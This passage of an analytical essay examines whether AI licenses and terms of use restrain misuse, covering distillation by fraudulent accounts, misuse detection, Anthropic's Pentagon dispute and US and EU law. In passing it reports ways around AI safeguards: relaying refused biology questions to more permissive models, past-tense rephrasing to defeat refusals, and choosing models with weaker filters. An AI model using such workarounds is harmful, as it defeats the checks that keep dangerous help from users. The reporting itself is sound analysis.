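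Three years later, McDuff and colleagues, again including Contractor, reported that tools for tracking whether people obey the clauses were "severely lacking". Existing scanners can often detect that a program uses a restricted model, but not what someone does with it. The researchers suggest putting identifying marks in models and their outputs, which could help trace a harmful image or text to the model that produced it, though the developer would still have to find the person responsible. They also expect some developers to use technical methods that make a model perform badly at forbidden tasks.

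Mitchell, the lawyer whose blog post is discussed earlier, wonders whether the people who wrote these licenses wanted to express ethical concern more than to pursue unethical users, and he thinks the terms could have done more to target unethical uses. The developers who adopted the licenses also seem to have had mixed aims. McDuff and colleagues (2024) interviewed four of them and found a common tension between wanting to share their work openly and worrying about how people would use it. A license can ease that tension for the developer whether or not it changes what users do.

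The evidence that the clauses reflect shared norms among licensors is stronger than the evidence that they create norms among users. In the 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues compared seven licenses, almost all of which restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal uses. The researchers also built an online tool for writing customized RAILs, and people used it to create more than 300 licenses in 14 months. These findings don't show whether the people who downloaded the licensed models read the restrictions or changed their plans because of them.

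### Whether companies change their plans

The claim about law-abiding companies is plausible. Amazon and Google avoided database code whose licenses restricted its use, and some software projects removed Crockford's tools, whose license forbids using them for evil, even though they had no plans to do so.

At least some companies pass the terms on. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, lists the models it offers with links to their licenses and acceptable use policies, and tells customers they are responsible for complying. This is the kind of legal review Contractor and colleagues had in mind. The list gives customers a chance to read the rules, which many users of the StarCoder applications did not get, but it does not show that any customer gave up a forbidden use.

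The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organization, first released Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under a license with behavioral-use clauses that it had written itself. It later switched to a license without them. The original terms had not stopped the institute from releasing its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under the Apache license. The first OLMo models came out under that license in February 2024, about two months before the switch, although McDuff and colleagues report that the switch enabled the institute to release OLMo this way. There is also no sign that the original terms prevented a harmful use.

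Google's decision to drop the Gemma restrictions suggests that some companies found them a nuisance, though Google was also promoting a new product and had reason to present the change as a favor to developers. In January 2024, RAILs were the second most common license type on Hugging Face by number of models but only fourth by downloads. Cautious companies may have avoided RAIL-licensed models, but it is at least as likely that the model count included thousands of little-used variants of Stable Diffusion.

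A company that avoids a restricted model can usually find an unrestricted one. Suppose a start-up wants to sell automated medical advice, which StarCoder's license forbids. The company could comply by using a Qwen model instead, and patients would get the same service. The restriction would affect patients only if the substitute were worse or more expensive, or if reading the clause convinced the company that the idea was unsafe.

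No published study seems to have measured how often companies change a planned use because of these clauses. Researchers could ask corporate lawyers which models they rejected and what the company did next. They could also treat the change in Gemma's license as a natural experiment, with Llama as the comparison. If the old restrictions held companies back, the number of products built on Gemma in the fields that Google used to restrict should have grown more after April 2026 than the number of similar products built on Llama. This test would measure what people did with a model, which the label audits cannot do. However, it would only capture products that companies announced, and any increase could also reflect Gemma 4's greater capability.

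## Terms of use for AI models run by their developers

The developer of a hosted model keeps much of the control that the developer of an open-weight model gives up. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send it requests from an account. The host can log each request, scan it automatically and refuse to answer. It can also close the account, so V in the deterrence model is the value of all the future use the user hoped to make of the AI model. NSO could also cut off its spyware customers, but it said it could not see what they were doing.

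The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude. Training makes the model more likely to follow human intentions. Automated safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it. The usage policy, which customers accept, lists forbidden uses. Only the policy is a contract, and the training and safeguards work just as well on users who have never read it.

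### How developers find misuse

Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, tips from partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then try to identify who is responsible, ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards.

Some users make violations easy to detect by describing their own operations to the model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage criticism of the United States, and who also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that investigators compared a user's account of certain tactics with public posts and found matching activity against Chinese dissidents and critics around the world.

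Other misuse looks harmless in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users. It answered in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app. Investigators could see the fraud only when they looked at the operation as a whole.

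The person who breaks the terms of use is not always the person who accepted them. In one series of break-ins, hackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The same was true of the borrowed login in the UK Biobank case.

Banned users can also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. It then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to competitors' more permissive models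 instead.

Anthropic found it easier to enforce a rule about users' location than one about their intent. Two other research programs used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Claude's biology filter let most of this work through by design, because it targets known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Drug makers that refused to sell to prisons had a similar advantage, because they could enforce that rule without judging a buyer's intent.

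### What the number of bans shows

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies between February 2024 and October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and said they were only a subset of its bans in that period. The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report are a poor guide to typical misuse because the company chose them for being notable or new.

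None of these figures gives a compliance rate, because the number of undetected violators is unknown. Like Facebook's count of suspended apps, they depend partly on how closely the company looks for violations. A company may also see only part of an operation, because some groups use different AI models at different stages of their work, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

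Even the number of violators a developer has caught is hard to work out from its bans. One company may open thousands of accounts, so counting bans can greatly overstate the number. It could also understate the number, because several customers may share one account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on poxviruses to a single account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen unrelated customers.

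Searching a defined group of users is more informative. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the search could only include users whose affiliation Anthropic had discovered.

### Training rival models on Claude's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic also bars access from China.

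Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic made further accusations against the same three companies and four others. The table gives the figures for the five companies with reported totals.

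| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
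| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The exchanges in the table add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February total. The two totals cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic had improved its detection, so distillation may not have grown that much. Not every exchange became training data, since Zhipu, for example, also used Claude to grade answers and clean up text. But if the accusations are correct, bans and public exposure in February did not stop DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

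According to Anthropic, the companies reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and pass requests through them. Moonshot also secretly forwarded some of its own customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and then used some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers, probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. That customer had no reason to think Anthropic's terms applied or that Anthropic could see the footage.

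Withdrawing access is a weak deterrent when users can open false accounts. In the February campaigns, the average account produced about 670 exchanges (16 million ÷ 24,000). If a replacement account cost $10, losing each account at that point would add about 1.5 cents to the cost of an exchange. V is then the price of a new account, however valuable Claude is to the company. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

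A company can also obtain the exchanges without opening an account. SenseTime, another accused developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. SenseTime's position resembles that of the stranger in *ProCD* who finds the discs on the street, although it also used Claude directly to write its distillation software.

The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that none of the three named in February had responded to the allegations or to requests for comment when its article appeared. In response to a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models in 2025, DeepSeek told reviewers at Nature that its R1 model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that its training data from the web could contain text written by other companies' models. Fortune (2026) pointed to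 uncertainty over where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check most of its attributions because it has released only some of its evidence. If Anthropic has traced the false accounts correctly, their use suggests that the companies knew they would be refused under their own names.

Anthropic's response has been mostly technical. It looks for patterns that link accounts to a proxy service, attributes those accounts to an organization and bans them together. Users it suspects may have to verify their identity. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

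### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Government customers can be hard to monitor even when they use their own names. In August 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, in a project that began in 2022. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but a review that the company announced in May 2025 had found no evidence that Israel's military had broken them.

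Microsoft opened a second review after the article. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's business records rather than the recordings, because the company promises customers not to inspect their content. The records supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

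So Microsoft could have cut the unit off at any time, but did so only after journalists had supplied the evidence. It announced the withdrawal seven weeks after the article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal ended Microsoft's part in the project and probably caused the unit some trouble and expense, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance. Microsoft continued to serve other parts of the Israeli military.

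### Anthropic's limits on the US military

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. The terms for military work were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, described them as "a purely contractual limit". Her findings show that Anthropic had little of the control developers usually have over models they host.

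| | Commercial Claude | Claude on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot block anything |
| Anthropic's view of use | Can investigate suspicious accounts, unless a privacy agreement hides the content | Cannot see the requests |
| Response to a breach | Can ban the account | Cannot access, change or shut down the model |

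Anthropic could thus see surveillance footage from a user who was probably in the Chinese military, and whom it had never agreed to serve, but it could not see the US military's requests. Its main practical power over the Pentagon was to withhold its next model.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defense contracts, or to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

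Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the military up to six months to phase them out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in two courts.

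The courts disagreed. On August 27 Lin struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but a model can also refuse a request because of its training, as commercial Claude did with some requests from a federal health agency in 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the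 full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

By September, the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI workload off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to finish the move within weeks. Hegseth had told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than NSO said it lost by cutting off customers.

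There appears to be no public evidence that the military used Claude for either forbidden purpose, or that it dropped a plan because of the terms. Anthropic may not know whether either happened. War with Iran began the day after Trump's order, while the military was still using Claude. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

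Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision in such cases. If so, the strike was probably not autonomous warfare under Anthropic's terms, and those terms would have allowed whatever Claude contributed. Newsweek reported that officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

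### Separating the contract from control of the service

The best evidence on whether written bans or safeguards matter more comes from users who faced the same ban but different safeguards. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which, according to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic's terms forbade distilling both Fable and Opus, so the written ban can't explain the switch from Fable to Opus.

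A researcher used Claude from an unsupported region for weeks to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher was also limited to Anthropic's least capable class of models, because the filters on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. The researcher broke the rules throughout, but Anthropic's control of the service probably reduced the harm.

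These users had already decided to break the terms, however, so we can't infer much from them about customers who take contracts seriously. A software company whose lawyers read the ban on building competing models might abandon a plan to do so, and its decision would never appear in a threat report. The Pentagon's behavior is some evidence that terms can matter even to a customer nobody is watching. It could have quietly ignored terms that Anthropic had no way to check, but it spent months trying to remove them. Officials may have expected to obey the contract, feared a leak, or objected on principle to a supplier setting limits on military operations.

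Most of the effects that developers have documented, such as blocked requests and users moving to weaker models, come from their control of the service. The contract helps by telling customers the rules and giving the developer clear grounds to close an account, but a filter would still block requests without a usage policy. No one knows how many customers the policy itself restrains. Developers could find out more easily than most licensors, because they can see much of what their customers do. They could remind a random half of their business customers about one restriction, leave the safeguards unchanged, and compare how often each half breaks it.

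## Whether AI model terms can be enforced, and the laws that rely on them

A developer that hosts a model can close an account without going to court, but it needs a legal claim to get damages or to stop someone who already has a copy of its model. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that such a claim would often fail under US law.

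### Copyright in weights and outputs

The GPL lawsuits worked because programmers owned the copyright in their code, so they could sue companies that had never signed anything. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI developers have an equivalent right in a model's outputs or in its weights, the numbers that training produces.

The US Copyright Office protects only work with a human author. In guidance from 2023, it compared prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone who asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare does not choose the rhymes or the words. If anyone owns part of the result, it is more likely a user who rewrote it than the developer. Developers hardly dispute this. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, give users all the company's rights, "if any", in Claude's outputs.

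Developers choose the data and the training method, but software sets the model's weights automatically. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and Henderson and Lemley think weights are probably functional in this sense. A possible objection is that copyright covers the 1s and 0s of an ordinary program, which people can't easily read either. Henderson and Lemley reply that those digits, unlike weights, are a translation of something a programmer wrote. Weights are therefore probably not copyrightable, though a court could still find enough human creativity in the choices behind a model to protect them.

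A developer could also claim that its model contains copyrighted training data. But the developer usually doesn't own that data, and would concede a point that authors are trying to prove against AI companies in court. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the weights, but users can run them with other software.

### Who has agreed to the terms

Without copyright, a developer would have to rely mainly on contract. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they sampled. US courts generally treat online terms as contracts. They usually hold users to terms accepted by clicking "I agree", but usually not to terms a visitor would have to go looking for. Their rulings are less predictable when a sign-in page merely announces that terms apply.

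Meta requires people to click to accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page. But Henderson and Lemley found that Stability AI ran a page on Hugging Face where people could use its image model without seeing a link to any terms.

A valid contract does not bind people who never agreed to it, as the court explained in *ProCD*, so OpenAI's terms may not bind a rival that trains on answers a ChatGPT customer has posted online. The customer may not have breached the terms either, because AI companies generally let users share outputs. People who get a republished open-weight model without its license are also not parties to the contract. If copyright doesn't protect the model, they don't need the developer's permission to use it.

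### When other law displaces or fails to support the terms

Copyright preemption, which defeated some of the scraping claims described earlier, could also defeat claims against people who did agree to the terms. It can apply even to text or pictures that copyright does not protect. A developer might therefore have no copyright in the outputs and also lose its contract claim, if a court found that the claim would give it the equivalent of a copyright.

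The result may depend on where the developer sues. Henderson and Lemley expect the federal appeals courts based in New York and Cincinnati to be skeptical of such contract claims, and the Chicago court that decided *ProCD* to be more receptive. They also note that no court had squarely decided whether machine-written text is the kind of work that preemption covers.

Under Judge Alsup's decision against X, defendants can also argue that a contract conflicts with the purposes of copyright law. *Contractual Override* (2025) points out that even a real copyright owner's rights are subject to limits that Congress wrote into the statute, such as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A contract that forbids all copying would remove that limit.

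Other laws add little in Henderson and Lemley's view:

- The main US anti-hacking law does not cover someone who has permission to use a computer and uses it for a forbidden purpose, under a 2021 Supreme Court decision. A person who talks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question is probably in that position.
- The ban on bypassing technical protections applies to protections for copyrighted works. A model's trained refusals are a poor fit, partly because users can sometimes get past them just by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office concluded that getting around these safeguards was not circumvention under that law.
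- A claim for interfering with computer equipment generally requires harm to the equipment itself, at least in California. Ordinary queries to a chatbot rarely cause any.

### Terms against competition and terms against misuse

Henderson and Lemley think terms that restrict competition are the most vulnerable. A ban on training a rival model on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers controls copying and adaptation, much as a copyright would. A claim to enforce it would closely resemble the lyrics website's failed claim against Google. Courts may also reject such terms as anticompetitive. In 1990 one appeals court ruled against a software license that barred the customer from competing for 99 years. A developer enforcing such a ban would also be in an awkward position, because many AI companies argue that copyright law lets them train on other people's work without permission.

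Courts are more likely to enforce a ban on commercial use, because it resembles a requirement that businesses pay, which courts usually enforce. But the ban can also exclude a competitor that is willing to pay.

Responsible-use terms, which forbid harmful conduct, can be defended on more grounds. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group using ChatGPT to write deceptive replies to real people on social media. If OpenAI sued the organizers, it could argue that it objected to the deception and the harm to its own business, not to the copying of text. Bans on malware or impersonation also have little to do with copyright.

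Some terms presented as responsible use are more closely tied to copying. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if they infringed other people's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." A claim under that term would depend on copying, so copyright law might preempt it. Specific terms that have little to do with copying are the most likely to survive. Even these could fail if more judges adopt Alsup's reasoning, although he said that privacy laws, for example, should not be preempted.

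Developers have more commercial reason to sue a rival than to sue someone who uses a model to harass strangers. They are therefore most likely to go to court over terms that restrict rivals, which Henderson and Lemley think courts are least likely to uphold. Seed companies' enforcement followed a similar pattern.

### Whether developers have sued

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that model developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce these terms. They considered sexual images made without the subject's consent an ideal test case, since the licenses of widely used image models forbid them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that produced such images, but no developer did. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest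 the notices.

Cost is unlikely to deter companies of this size from suing to enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers fear setting a precedent. Losing a case could strengthen the preemption argument against everyone's terms, and winning one could help websites enforce their own terms against AI companies that scrape their sites.

Two lawsuits come close to being exceptions. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI service and make harmful images. It won a court order that let it seize a website the group relied on. The group had broken Microsoft's terms of use, but Microsoft sued mainly under anti-hacking and other laws. Those laws would be much less useful against an ordinary customer, because the group, unlike a customer, had no right to use the accounts.

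The other suit began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, accused its competitor Pathway Medical of using a false medical identity to extract the service's hidden instructions. The claims included breach of the terms of use and theft of trade secrets. DRI's *Defending the Algorithm* (2026), a guide for defense lawyers, includes the case in the first wave of AI litigation. OpenEvidence was suing over its own hosted service, so this is arguably a developer enforcing AI terms, though the terms protected it from a competitor. Neither suit tested whether a developer can enforce a responsible-use license on a model that people have downloaded.

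The distillation that Anthropic alleged in 2026 would make another good test case.

### Known customers, patents and trade secrets

The argument is much weaker against a company that negotiated and signed a contract. Even Alsup distinguished mass online terms from a deal between two sophisticated parties. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from what a system learns through training and use, and describes how companies use contracts to decide who gets that learning.

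With a signed license, a data owner knows who received the data and what that party promised. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a suit by Fastcase, which had licensed a database of court decisions to a company called Alexi for a stated purpose. Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the data to train and run a competing AI research product without trying to renegotiate. Alexi has denied any breach, and Fastcase may lose.

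Patents could be enforced against people who never agreed to any terms, as Monsanto's was in *Bowman*, but they are harder to use against harmful conduct. A patent on a training method would not stop someone who only runs the finished model to write fraudulent emails. Some AI patents also face objections that they cover only abstract mathematics. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026) describes official guidance under which a broad reference to training a neural network avoids that problem, while naming particular training algorithms invites closer examination.

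Trade secret law might help a company that keeps its weights private. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a theory that a model's learned abilities are a secret that the owner shares only through controlled access. On this view, distillation differs from buying a product and taking it apart, a form of reverse engineering that trade secret law allows. Henderson and Lemley argue, however, that reverse engineering is lawful and that standard online terms should not be able to forbid it. The theory doesn't help developers of open-weight models, who can't keep weights secret after publishing them.

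### Effects without a court victory

A term that would probably fail in court can still deter a careful company. Suppose a company would owe $400,000 in damages if it lost a lawsuit, and would spend $100,000 on its defense whatever the result. If the developer has only a 25 percent chance of winning, the company's expected loss once sued is 0.25 × $400,000 + $100,000 = $200,000. That is less than half the $500,000 it would lose if defeat were certain, but it may still exceed the profit from the forbidden use.

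Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may obey to avoid a lawsuit they would probably win, and say they have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Newman and Sawicki, citing the research on noncompetes, suggest penalizing companies that keep using void terms. In their sample, nearly all the terms let the provider demand compensation if a user broke certain promises about copyright, even unwittingly. Such threats may work less well when a company has put little effort into its terms. Adept AI's terms said they were governed by the law of "[State/Country]", apparently because nobody had filled in the template.

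Llama 3.2's policy forbids users to remove its safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley warn that such a rule may discourage researchers who want to test the safeguards while doing nothing to stop a criminal. They would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, but they acknowledge that a company's terms can forbid some hate speech that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning.

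### California's license duties

California's AI Transparency Act relies partly on license terms. Developers of widely used AI systems must be able to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio those systems generate. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to preserve this ability. A developer that learns a licensee has removed it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

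Henderson and Lemley call this a best-effort approach that gives people very little incentive to comply. That may be too pessimistic, because the statute requires licensees to stop after revocation, and state and local government lawyers can ask a court to enforce that duty. A licensee could therefore face a court order even if the developer never sued.

But the 96-hour deadline for revoking a license starts only when the developer discovers the change, so a developer that never looks may never have to act. Even after the license is revoked, a downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working. Some open-source licenses, including the Apache license, grant permission irrevocably, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to revoke. An amendment in October 2025 moved the Act's effective date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026.

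### The NTIA's suggestion

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on the risks of open-weight models. Meta pointed to its acceptable use policy for Llama 2, which prohibited certain high-risk uses. The NTIA's report then mentioned a possible policy under which a government agency would review and approve a model's license before the developer released the weights.

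Such a review could catch a missing or badly drafted restriction, but it would not show whether anyone obeyed the restrictions. The report presented the idea only as an option, and recommended monitoring the risks of open-weight models instead of restricting them at that time. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the report.

### The EU AI Act and open-source models

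The EU AI Act treats an acceptable use policy mainly as information to disclose. Developers of general-purpose models must include any acceptable use policy that applies in the technical documentation they prepare for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act does not require developers to adopt such a policy or to sue people who break it. The documentation duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

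Open-source models are exempt from this documentation, though their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that a model loses the exemption if its license:

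- allows only research or non-commercial use
- forbids people to distribute the model
- restricts use once a company has more than a certain number of users
- requires a separate commercial license for particular uses.

Llama's license would probably fail this test, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for separate permission. The guidelines do allow a license to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory. StarCoder's ban on creating malware would seem to qualify, but its requirement that users disclose machine-written text is harder to classify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could draw the line elsewhere.

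The Act classes the most powerful models as posing systemic risk, and these models don't qualify for the exemption under any license. Their developers therefore can't lose the exemption by adding use restrictions.
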